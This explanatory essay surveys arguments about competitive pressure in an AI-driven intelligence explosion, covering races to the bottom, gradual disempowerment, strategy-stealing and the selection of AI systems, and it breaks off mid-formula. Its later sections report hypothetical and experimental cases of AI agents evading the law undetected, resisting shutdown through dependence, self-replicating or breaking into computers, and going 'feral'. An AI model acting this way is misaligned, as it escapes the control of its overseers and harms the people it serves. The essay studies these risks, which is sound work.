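# New competitive pressures as a grand challenge of the intelligence explosion

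## What MacAskill and Moorhouse argue

The phrase "new competitive pressures" comes from Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very fast progress in AI would mean for the world. It refers to the worry that, if technology and industry grew explosively, companies and countries that cut corners, grabbed resources or made threats might gain power at the expense of those that held back. The need to keep up might also push people to let AI do work and make decisions that they would rather have kept for themselves.

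MacAskill is a philosopher at Oxford and a founding figure of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He now works mainly on advanced AI at Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper in March 2025. He also discussed much of the argument with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, where he called the same group of problems "adverse selection pressures".

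### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the premise that AI could soon pack a century of technological progress into ten years. They base this on growth rates. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. At the rates of early 2025, the amount of work AI systems can do was growing at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability became about ten times cheaper each year and developers had about 2.5 times as much hardware to run models on. While AI does little research, its growth adds little to total research effort. Once AI does as much research as people do, its growth rate largely determines how fast the total grows.

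MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model in which ideas get harder to find and extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Under these assumptions, making a century's progress in a decade requires research effort to rise about 600-fold over the ten years, or roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches the human total. That is a ten-million-fold rise in a decade, enough for more than three hundred years' worth of progress. Because physical experiments and equipment would slow this down, they increase the requirement to a 10,000-fold rise. Their scenarios still exceed it, and they judge a century's progress in a decade more likely than not. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, do not share many of his views on AI. He thought the best objection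 was that an AI able to do everything a human scientist does may be a long way off.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does most research, including research on AI, so progress becomes many times faster than before. Better AI may find better algorithms, which make still better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that this loop would speed up rather than fizzle out, but their premise does not depend on it speeding up. They also expect an industrial explosion to follow, in which AI and robots build factories that build more factories, so human labour no longer limits growth. This may matter more than the software for competition between countries, because differences in their policies would lead to differences in the size of their economies.

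MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a grand challenge if how it is handled significantly affects the value of present and future life. Their exact threshold is low. Decisions about the development must change the expected value of all life originating on Earth by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. A development can therefore qualify without threatening extinction, for example a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently keep 1% of all resources. AI takeover is also on their list, and competitive pressures between people matter mostly if it does not happen. MacAskill, who put the existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, therefore has more reason to worry about these pressures than someone who puts it at 90%.

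### Races to the bottom

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two processes, selection and adjustment. In selection, the balance of power shifts between actors whose behavior stays the same. Suppose a technology speeds up growth but is dangerous, as superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) may be. Countries that take shortcuts on safety get ahead, so more and more of the world's wealth and force ends up with those that care least about the danger. The same can happen with ethical limits, such as environmental rules or legal protection for AI systems whose welfare may matter morally, and with resources that nobody owns yet, which go to whoever is most willing to grab them. In adjustment, careful actors see a rival pulling ahead and lower their own standards to keep up.

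An invented example shows how quickly selection can work. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the careful one doubles every 12 months while the reckless one doubles every 10. After ten years the careful economy has grown 1,024-fold and the reckless one 4,096-fold, so the reckless economy's share of the total has risen from 50% to 80%. At more familiar speeds, with doubling times of 24 and 20 years, the faster economy would hold only about 51% after a decade and would need 120 years to become twice the size of the other. The careful economy in the fast case is about a thousand times larger than when it started, but its share has fallen to 20%, and relative position is what counts in a war or a scramble for territory.

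Even at historical growth rates, a country that grows more slowly can fall far behind over decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the United States had grown at about 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020, instead of about 3%, its economy would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's.

Both examples assume steady growth rates. In a footnote on economic concentration, the paper also gives a toy model in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. An economy's size at time t is e^(t^n), with n greater than 1. A second economy follows the same curve with a head start of c, so its size is e^((t+c)^n). With n = 2 and c = 1, the second economy is e^(2t+1) times as large as the first, or about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth (n = 1), the ratio would stay at about 2.7. So a fixed head start in time becomes a widening lead in relative size,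 even though neither economy has better policies.

The model is only suggestive. Its units of time are arbitrary, and it leaves out the copying, theft and trade by which laggards catch up. It also rewards being early rather than being reckless, though skipping safety work is one way to be early. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a technological lead is temporary by default, because the leader's progress eventually slows and the second country catches up. He thinks the lead becomes permanent if the leader has meanwhile used it to take unclaimed resources, such as the high seas for floating solar farms or, later, the far larger supply of solar energy in space.

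MacAskill worries mainly that authoritarian states would gain, because they can force their people to consume less and reinvest more, as Stalin did, and can drop regulations that hinder building. The paper's sketch of automated industry shows why reinvestment matters. If factories can build copies of themselves in two years and a country devotes 75% of them to doing so, its stock of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years, or about 16-fold in a decade. With 40% (a figure chosen here for comparison), the stock would grow about fivefold in the same period.

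Protections for AI systems would slow economic growth, much as a lower savings rate does. MacAskill pointed out that if AIs kept half of the surplus from their labour, their owners could not reinvest that half, and that welfare rules would slow growth further. A country that granted these protections could fall behind one that did not, regardless of which was morally right.

Selection of this kind happens only if recklessness gives countries an advantage, and it may not. If accidents mostly hurt the countries that caused them, selection would favor careful countries instead. The argument is strongest for dangers that harm everyone, or for risks that a reckless country happens to survive. It also requires some country to abandon restraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one would be enough, because any country that waived permits and grew as fast as it could would soon hold most of the world's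 industry. Yet countries do sometimes hold back together without a treaty. In the interview, MacAskill mentioned human cloning, which no country has pursued though the technology has long been within reach, and the worldwide outcry when He Jiankui, who was later imprisoned, produced genetically edited twins in China. MacAskill's explanation was that the world has something like a shared culture, though no shared government. He doubted that this restraint would last once many countries could build a factory that copies itself every month.

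Adjustment can begin much sooner than selection because it requires only the fear of losing. A company may cut its testing because it expects a rival to cut first, before either has gained a customer. The damage is also harder to see. If the careful economy in the example above dropped its safeguards and doubled every 10 months too, each side would still hold half of the total after ten years, and neither market shares nor national output would reveal a problem. Adjustment may also leave nobody who holds the careful actors' values, whereas selection leaves a weakened group who still do and might bargain for them. Wealth pushes against both processes. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that societies spend more on safety as incomes rise, so people might be less willing to take risks if AI made them much richer before it became very dangerous.

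Value erosion, the second danger on the list, can happen without a reckless actor. The term comes from unpublished notes by the researcher Allan Dafoe. As AI systems become more competent than people at running firms, governments and cultural life, people voluntarily hand over one function after another, each time for a sensible reason. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. Those who hand over functions fastest gain an advantage, at least for a time, and people in general lose influence. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that such automation would make people worse off, only that competition might bring it about whether or not it does, and that things worth preserving could be lost as a result.

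### Blackmail technology

New technology could also make extortion easier, for instance by putting weapons of mass killing within reach of more groups. Extortion works best for groups that care least about lives, including their own, because their threats are more believable. To the extent that it works, these groups gain power. Suppose a group demands money and threatens to do something that would kill a great many people, including its own members. If the target refuses, the group would gain nothing by carrying out the threat and would lose everything it values. The target knows that a group that cares about those lives would back down, but a group that is callous, or unhinged enough to seem so, might go ahead. If the target thinks there is a one in ten chance of that, it has reason to give up as much as a tenth of what it would lose in the disaster.

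Caring about others also makes an actor more vulnerable to threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future in which someone could create digital beings and threaten to make them suffer. This threat would work only on a target who cares about those beings.

MacAskill and Moorhouse overstate the point when they write that a group which values many lives "cannot credibly threaten to destroy them". Nuclear deterrence has relied for decades on states doing roughly that. They also acknowledge, when discussing commitment technology, that advanced AI could let a country bind itself to retaliate even where retaliation would hurt it. A group that values those lives can therefore make its threats credible if it is willing to bind itself in this way, though a callous group would not need to.

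Targets can also commit themselves in advance. If a country is known never to give in to blackmail, nobody gains by threatening it. Wiblin put a version of this to MacAskill in a discussion of how groups with different values might bargain over resources. MacAskill had described someone who deliberately changes their own preferences so that they like suffering, because the prospect of what they might then do forces others to offer more. Wiblin suggested that the other side could refuse on principle to be exploited this way. MacAskill replied that this produces the worst case of all. The target says "I don't trade with blackmailers", but the blackmailer has already changed their preferences and cannot change them back, so they go ahead.

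The disagreement is about timing and belief, because a refusal deters only if the blackmailer knows about it, and believes it, before making any commitment of their own. When both sides can commit, each has a reason to do it first, and if both do, the threat is carried out. Refusal also doesn't help against someone who wants the harm for its own sake. So a policy of refusal would probably reduce the rewards of blackmail, perhaps by a lot, and weaken the selection effect that MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about, but some threats could still go wrong. MacAskill said that he had not looked deeply into the question. He and Moorhouse took up the wider subject of bargaining between value systems that August in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Forethought wrote in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary for its newsletter, that threats may be hard to prevent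 and could leave the future worse than nothing.

### Super-strategy

Some people gain power more by outmanoeuvring others than by persuading them. They play opponents off against each other, bend the rules, find loopholes and arrange matters so that other groups go along with their plans. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to give every user this skill at a level beyond the best human teams. AI could work without rest, search huge amounts of data for leverage or compromising information, test thousands of strategies in simulation and predict how others would respond.

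This is the weakest of the four arguments. If every user has a brilliant strategist, the advantages may largely cancel out, and a target could ask its own AI to spot the trap. Elsewhere in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help people detect subtle manipulation. Super-strategy would favour the ruthless only if the best models stay in few hands, in which case the problem is unequal access, or if unscrupulous plans tend to beat decent ones when both sides plan well. They do not argue for the second claim, and it is far from obvious, since a reputation for double-dealing drives away allies.

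### Forces on the other side

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not treat competition as an evil. Their list of grand challenges also includes an opportunity, cooperative AI, which is the use of AI to help rivals find, negotiate, verify and keep agreements. Many deals fail because each side would have to reveal secrets to reach them. Two AI negotiators could share the secrets, settle the terms, report only the deal and forget the rest. This would benefit both rivals and anyone endangered by their race.

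They also grant that competition has been a major force for human progress. Rival firms bring down prices and widen the range of goods, and rivalry in science and culture favours ideas that are true or useful. They expect selection to favour honesty and reliability in AI models too, because buyers in an open market will probably prefer such models, though they note that this is an assumption.

MacAskill and Moorhouse specifically praise "non-coercive" competition. When firms compete for customers, a firm that treats people badly can lose them because they are free to go elsewhere. People can't walk away in the same way from a blackmailer, or from a neighbouring country that outgrows its rivals by ignoring a shared danger. The good record of markets is therefore some reason for optimism about which AI models people will buy, but much less reason for optimism about which states or groups will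 end up with power.

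## Whether good values lose out under long competition

Competition has already changed human life in a way few people would have wanted. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi uses this case to argue that competition may also determine the long-run future, whatever people would prefer.

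### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. More precisely, the most powerful actors would have chosen a very different direction if they had been able to coordinate beforehand. Such a future need not be bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied, as well as competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

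The result could last if technology stopped advancing, because whatever practices won at that point would keep winning. Competition might also change what the competitors want, so that anyone who later gained control of events would choose with altered values. Digital minds that could copy and edit themselves might change quickly, coming to enjoy work more or fear failure more. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete.

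Modern history seems to count against the view that good values lose out under long competition. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, though it is generally safer and the restrictions have probably slowed their growth somewhat, and no rival has displaced them as a result. Assadi replies that modern conditions are unusual, because people live far above subsistence and technology changes so fast that selection has little time to weed out practices that do badly at any given level of technology. By this reasoning, the pressure would be greatest after an intelligence explosion, once inventions had run out. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a much shorter period. Their worry makes sense only if differences in growth are large enough to shift power within a few years.

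Assadi names three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. It might form by consent or by conquest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and a similar jump might take a country from 15% to something like 95%. But a world government could become a tyranny, with no rival country where its subjects could see a better life. It would also have to last, and even a million years is only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth.

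Strong multilateral coordination could do the same job without a single ruler. Assadi points to the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s divided their waters into spots, drew lots for them, moved along one spot a day and policed the scheme themselves. Rival states find this harder because they hide information from each other and can't bind themselves to keep promises. Technology may help with both problems, but it also helps cheaters. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest to expert readers but passed fake warheads as real. The winning program could pass an object that held very little fissile material.

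The third condition is a strong advantage for defence over attack. A group that could hold off any attacker could live as it liked, even if its way of life made it less competitive. Before ships could cross oceans, the sea gave hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands this kind of protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach.

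Assadi combines the conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who put these at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to put the probability of an evolutionary future at 21% or more. Getting below 1% requires either great confidence in one of the conditions or a good deal of confidence in all three (20% for each term gives 0.8%). These figures assume that neither extinction nor an AI takeover comes first. The bound also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. The nuclear power example gives some reason to doubt this, because uncoordinated countries may be able to act on preferences that put them at a disadvantage for a very long time.

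### When institutions stop needing people

An evolutionary future could bring the value erosion that Allan Dafoe, now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described in unpublished notes in 2019. He has published only briefly on the idea. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) starts with developers who cut corners on safety because safety slows them down in a race. He then generalises that if anything people value reduces performance, and competition is fierce enough, competitors have a reason to give it up. He suggests that privacy and relative equality may already be suffering in this way. In a handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) adds the example of Mark Zuckerberg, whose notes for an appearance before Congress included the warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

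Dafoe also considers the objection that people's lives have improved over centuries of economic and military competition. He answers that life did not clearly improve after the rise of farming. The gains since the industrial revolution may have come because machines made human work more productive, so states that wanted wealth and power needed educated, fairly free people who supported them, a need that AI could end.

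*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what might happen once institutions no longer need people, starting with the economy. Around 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI systems worked better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not. Most people would lose their wages and, with them, their influence over what the economy produces. In the milder version, people could stay rich through investments or state payments while their share of the economy shrank. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy until they couldn't afford necessities.

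Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed, which limited the harm it could do. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread without people passing it on, and faster than people could learn to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile persona called Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney entered training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models adopt the same persona.

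Finally, states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police who will obey orders. Governments that live off oil revenue tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar where AI supplies the tax revenue. AI could also staff the security forces, and rulers would then no longer have to fear that soldiers would refuse to shoot or that citizens would revolt.

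The comparison with oil states gives reasons for both concern and reassurance. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, so institutions can survive some loss of the state's dependence on its citizens, even though that dependence helped create them. But Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and there is no precedent for a state that needs neither.

These systems could check each other, with voters using the state to protect their place in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between the systems can do harm as easily as good, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both law and public attitudes. The remedy can also move the problem from one system to another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state while the state no longer depended on them. Redistribution would therefore not be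 enough by itself, though a democracy might notice this and protect voting rights as well.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption, that AI progresses without interruption while people lose power. Chip factories, power grids and research budgets rely on working institutions, so if those institutions decayed badly enough, AI progress might stall before people had lost control. This objection is strongest against scenarios of collapse, and weaker against the milder version of gradual disempowerment, in which the economy booms and institutions run smoothly but respond less and less to what people want.

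### Locusts and other hard cases

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepted that people will eventually be unable to compete as workers, but he thinks their values might still compete. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but it serves the parents' values. AI systems might likewise earn money and fight wars for people who could do neither. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could supervise AI labour, given its speed and complexity. Carlsmith assumed for the sake of argument that AI systems would serve their owners faithfully, and asked whether good values would still lose.

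Good values might lose out through negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than some available agreement would. Arms races are the standard example. Another is a race to settle space in which settlers burn most of the resources they find in order to arrive first, though all of them would prefer to go slower. Dafoe's 2022 chapter roughly estimates how much risk rivals might accept in such a race, using a simple auction model in which two rivals both pay what they bid. Each pays on average a third of what the prize is worth to them. Dafoe infers that a leader who wanted to win as badly as they wanted to avoid nuclear war would accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Real leaders might accept even more risk, because they can misjudge the danger or care too much about winning.

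Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, because every party gains from an agreement and better technology may make agreements easier. He is more worried about failures of the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. His main example is an agent with "locust" values, which wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as it can. Suppose that burning a galaxy would let an agent reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips would find this as wasteful as a person would, and both would gladly agree to stop, but the locust would refuse, because it wants to burn galaxies.

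Bargaining with a locust might still be possible. A destructive war uses up time and resources that could have gone into growth, so a locust might accept a border if it believed its neighbour could defend the border. But it would not agree to grow more slowly on its own side, and it would have good reason to cross as soon as it was strong enough.

More ordinary values could also be at a disadvantage. A group that refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies to choose from. If the most effective way to gain power involved tyranny or great suffering, a group that cared about avoiding them would have a reason to hold back that an indifferent rival lacked. People who want biological humans to survive must protect fragile bodies, which gives an enemy something to attack. Groups that don't mind if their successors have different values don't need to put effort into preventing it. A group that thinks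 carefully about whether to act may also move more slowly than a careless rival.

Agreements don't solve these problems, because at least one party doesn't want the outcome they would bring. The usual answer is to stop such agents from arising, or to keep them weak by limiting, for example, military growth and space settlement. Carlsmith finds this frightening, because the same controls could produce a totalitarian or stagnant world. He also thinks a locust world might be less empty than it sounds, because locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and perhaps any intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition.

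### The case that good values can keep up

The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies a looser version of this idea to AI. In one example, AI systems with bad goals control 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. If the people split into 99 groups, and each group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI systems, so the AI systems' expected share stays at 1%. Christiano credits this symmetry argument to the researcher Jessica Taylor.

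The argument that good values need not lose out relies on the people who hold them being patient. Suppose two civilisations start at the same size, and one reinvests everything while the other spends a tenth of its growth on art, leisure and care for the weak. By the time the first has doubled in size ten times, the second has doubled nine times and is half as large. By the time the first has doubled fifty times, the second is one thirty-second as large. The second could avoid falling behind by also reinvesting everything, and spending only once it was safe from attack. Anyone who cares mainly about the very long run loses little by waiting.

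Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI and decision theory, argued in the comments that people make mistakes about what they want, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than a rival that simply pursues its goal. He added that people may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that the AI he had in mind would not need detailed instructions. Its owners would want it to gather resources and keep them in control, and it could use everything its rivals knew about how to do so. He granted that people who care less about the distant future would end up with less influence over it. He thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage, but Dai thought that even this could destroy much of the future's potential value. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the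 time. He had proposed the assumption as a premise for other arguments and did not claim that it would hold by default.

People with good values might not need to grow as fast as every rival if they can trade. *Convergence and Compromise*, one of MacAskill's "Better Futures" essays, argues that groups with different aims can sometimes all get most of what they want, because they want different things. A minority that cares about doing good could then achieve much more than its share of resources would suggest. Threats would make such bargains harder, and so would locust values, because their holders want the same resources as everyone else and never have enough.

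The AI researcher Beren Millidge is optimistic for a different reason. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, he argued that competition produced human values. He used plankton to answer the common fear that, if AI systems copy themselves until resources run short, selection will strip away everything except the drive to grow. Plankton already live under similar pressure, but no single super-plankton has replaced all the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which lets many strategies coexist.

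He thinks kindness and honesty have a similar origin. A group whose members cooperate can beat people who fight alone, but it has to stop its members from cheating. Human brains can't work out in every case whether stealing would benefit them, so people learn a general rule against it and teach it to their children. Societies of AI systems might develop similar rules, and perhaps something like liberalism, which lets people who disagree work together.

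Millidge acknowledged that this depends heavily on conditions that AI may not meet. One system might become so strong that it no longer needed allies. If AI systems could read each other's minds, they might not need values that guard against cheating, and they might merge instead of trading. They might also be clever enough to always calculate the best moment to betray a partner, in which case they would cooperate only as long as it benefited them and never form moral rules.

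Readers of the published transcript based the strongest objection to his view on that last possibility. They argued that someone who cooperates only because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does, and that this isn't friendship in the sense people care about. Even unintelligent people drop habits that stop being useful, so a strategic AI could surely drop a habit of kindness. Other readers pointed out that AI systems could cooperate with each other without including people, just as humans cooperate on a vast scale with little benefit to most other animals.

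The objection makes a persuasive case that competition doesn't guarantee good values. But evolution gave people real affection, and they kept it after they became clever enough to calculate their own advantage. Millidge's argument therefore shows that competition can produce values worth having, at least among creatures of similar strength who can't see each other's true motives. Whether competition among AI systems would do the same depends on how closely they resemble such creatures.

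### Where the two sides differ

Much of the dispute depends on whether defence beats attack. If a settled star system could hold off any invader, agents with good values could grow as fast as they could until they were secure, then use their resources for what they cared about. They would lose only what rivals had reached first. If attackers had the advantage, the contest would never end, and using resources for anything else would be a permanent handicap. Nobody has experience of war between star systems. Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that it would favour defenders, but he isn't convinced, and Assadi also treats the question as open.

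The two sides also disagree about how much caring about outcomes slows an agent down. An agent that cares only about what happens at the end need not be slowed at all, since it can copy its rivals until then, as Christiano's argument requires. But if it also cares about what happens along the way, it will be slower whenever the fastest route involves cruelty, deceit or waste. A small slowdown matters little over a few doublings but a lot over fifty, so an optimist could accept this and still expect the race to finish before the slowdown became decisive. Good values may also bring advantages, because other groups have more reason to trust and join an agent that keeps its word even when breaking it would benefit the agent.

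The value of those advantages depends on how evenly power is spread. Millidge observed that being stronger than anyone else is very different from being stronger than everyone else combined. An agent in the first position still needs allies and has to worry about coalitions against it. An agent in the second position would get little practical benefit from a reputation for decency, and people would have to hope it was decent anyway.

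## Whether market selection makes AI systems less beneficial to people

Competition selects among AI systems as well as among the countries and groups that use them. Companies build new models from the ones that sold well and retire the rest, and rivals imitate whatever succeeds. After many rounds, the most common systems might be very good for people, because people chose them, or they might mainly be good at getting people to choose them.

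In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which natural selection takes place. The members of a population must differ (variation), their successors must resemble them (heredity), and some kinds must leave more successors than others (differential propagation). None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to ideas, products or software.

AI models meet all three conditions, at least loosely. They vary in their training, goals and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). They have a kind of heredity, because developers retrain old models, reuse their data and designs, and copy prompts that worked. An AI lineage is a line of systems that descend from one another in these ways and share inherited traits. Propagation differs because customers run many more copies of some models than of others.

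The Price equation describes what follows. In its simplest form, where successors inherit a trait unchanged, it is:

change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with number of successors ÷ average number of successors

A trait spreads if it is correlated with market success, even if it doesn't cause that success. If rude models happened to be cheaper to run, and buyers cared only about price, rude models would become more common.

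### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition among companies and armed forces will favour selfish AI. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat them both.

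Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will do better whenever an undetected offence would be profitable. Companies also save money by removing human checks once an agent has gone months without a mistake. If a company uses two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one that its daily operations depend on, it will probably keep the second for longer, even if nobody designed it to resist being switched off. Hendrycks thinks a few careful developers can't prevent this, because less careful ones will build systems that outcompete theirs. And AI generations could be so short that millions pass within a human lifetime.

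Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself to play better, but the reasons for its moves are much harder to examine. This shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but not AI becoming more selfish, unless "selfish" is defined very broadly. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, but a tractor that replaces farm workers would also meet that standard.

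The economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wanted the model to reflect that people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, and that most people don't want ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to include people's ability to set terms for an AI, much as an employer does for a worker, and to stop investing in one that shirks. Cowen ended by asking whether he could persuade Hendrycks, who had put the chance of doom above 80%, to lower that estimate slightly.

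*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models profit-seeking firms that use AI to help make products, including more AI. Some machines in the model distort production in favour of machines. Unless AI is perfectly transparent, these machines upset any efficient arrangement, and the only stable outcome reduces human consumption to catastrophically low levels. The profit motive alone therefore does not guarantee that firms will weed out such machines, and much depends on how well firms can inspect the AI they buy.

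### Domestic animals and aircraft

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop the point about human choice into a fuller reply. They accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding can too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this definition AI is domesticated, because people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. They argue that Hendrycks's conclusion relies on blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses.

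AI also differs from wild animals in how traits spread. Developers borrow ideas from rivals and can redesign a system in one large step, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes passed from parent to offspring. Even if an AI designed its own successors, which might be dangerous, it would choose their traits with foresight, unlike natural selection.

Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. An army could select them for lethality, as people breed some dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power.

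They do not think market competition by itself would make AI systems less beneficial to people. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers care about safety. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would lower its safety standards.

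Aviation is a favourable comparison, however, because crashes are widely reported and the passengers who choose the airline are the people at risk. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never learn it was bad, and a company whose AI misleads the public may profit from it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to understand than an aircraft. They compare its developers with early plant breeders, who knew nothing about DNA and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. The comparison seems fair, except that potato growers found out about the poison when someone fell ill.

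### The dispute in 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They think evolution makes AI more likely to depart from human goals, and that an evolving system need not be smarter than people to threaten them, a point that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research stressed in its announcement of the paper. Bacteria, for example, need very little intelligence to evolve resistance to antibiotics.

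In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an essay for Quillette, Boudry calls natural selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures. He finds it a more convincing basis for concern than the common argument that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to preserve itself. In a commentary in the same journal, though, he wrote that Müller and his co-authors had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime.

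In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because testers judge a complex system by its behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also pointed to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They concede that this copying did not result from evolution. The experiments show that one obstacle to feral AI has weakened, but not whether the copies would vary, compete and escape human control for long enough to evolve.

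Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that if society could collapse, people should act on the worst case. This argument concerns how much risk to accept, so Boudry could agree with it without changing his estimate of how near the danger is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) asked for a more practical, measurable standard for when the system around a model can evolve enough to justify controls.

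Another objection is that AI systems have no drive to survive. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that living things have this drive because they must constantly maintain themselves, whereas language models produce things for others and do not have it. This may be true of current models, but Hendrycks's argument does not depend on such a drive, since a company might keep an AI running simply because removing it would be a nuisance.

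Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao titled their 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science* "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous". Selection can make AI worse for people without making it selfish in any ordinary sense, because it only has to reward a trait that goes along with being less useful.

### Helping people as insurance

Much of this dispute is about whether human choices would keep AI beneficial. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) formally models those choices. In the model, some copies of an AI spend part of their resources helping people, while self-directed copies spend everything on making more copies, so helpful copies multiply more slowly in normal times. Helpful copies may also make people richer and better able to support AI, but this gives them no advantage because self-directed copies share the benefit without spending resources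 to produce it.

AI systems that help people can gain an advantage when a failure affects many copies at once. Copies in a lineage often depend on the same model weights, training infrastructure and computing resources, so one fault can disable thousands of them. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026. If people prefer to restore the copies that helped them, helping puts a lineage at a slight disadvantage in most years but saves it after a shared failure.

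Suppose 80% of years are normal, and in those years self-directed copies triple while helpful ones double. In the other 20%, a fault disables every copy and people restore only the helpful ones. Each lineage passes on a fixed probability f that a copy will be helpful, so every generation has the same mix. The lineage grows by a factor of 3(1 − f) + 2f, or 3 − f, in a normal year, and shrinks to a fraction f of its size in a failure year. Since growth compounds, its long-run rate is the average of the logarithms:

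long-run growth = 0.8 ln(3 − f) + 0.2 ln f

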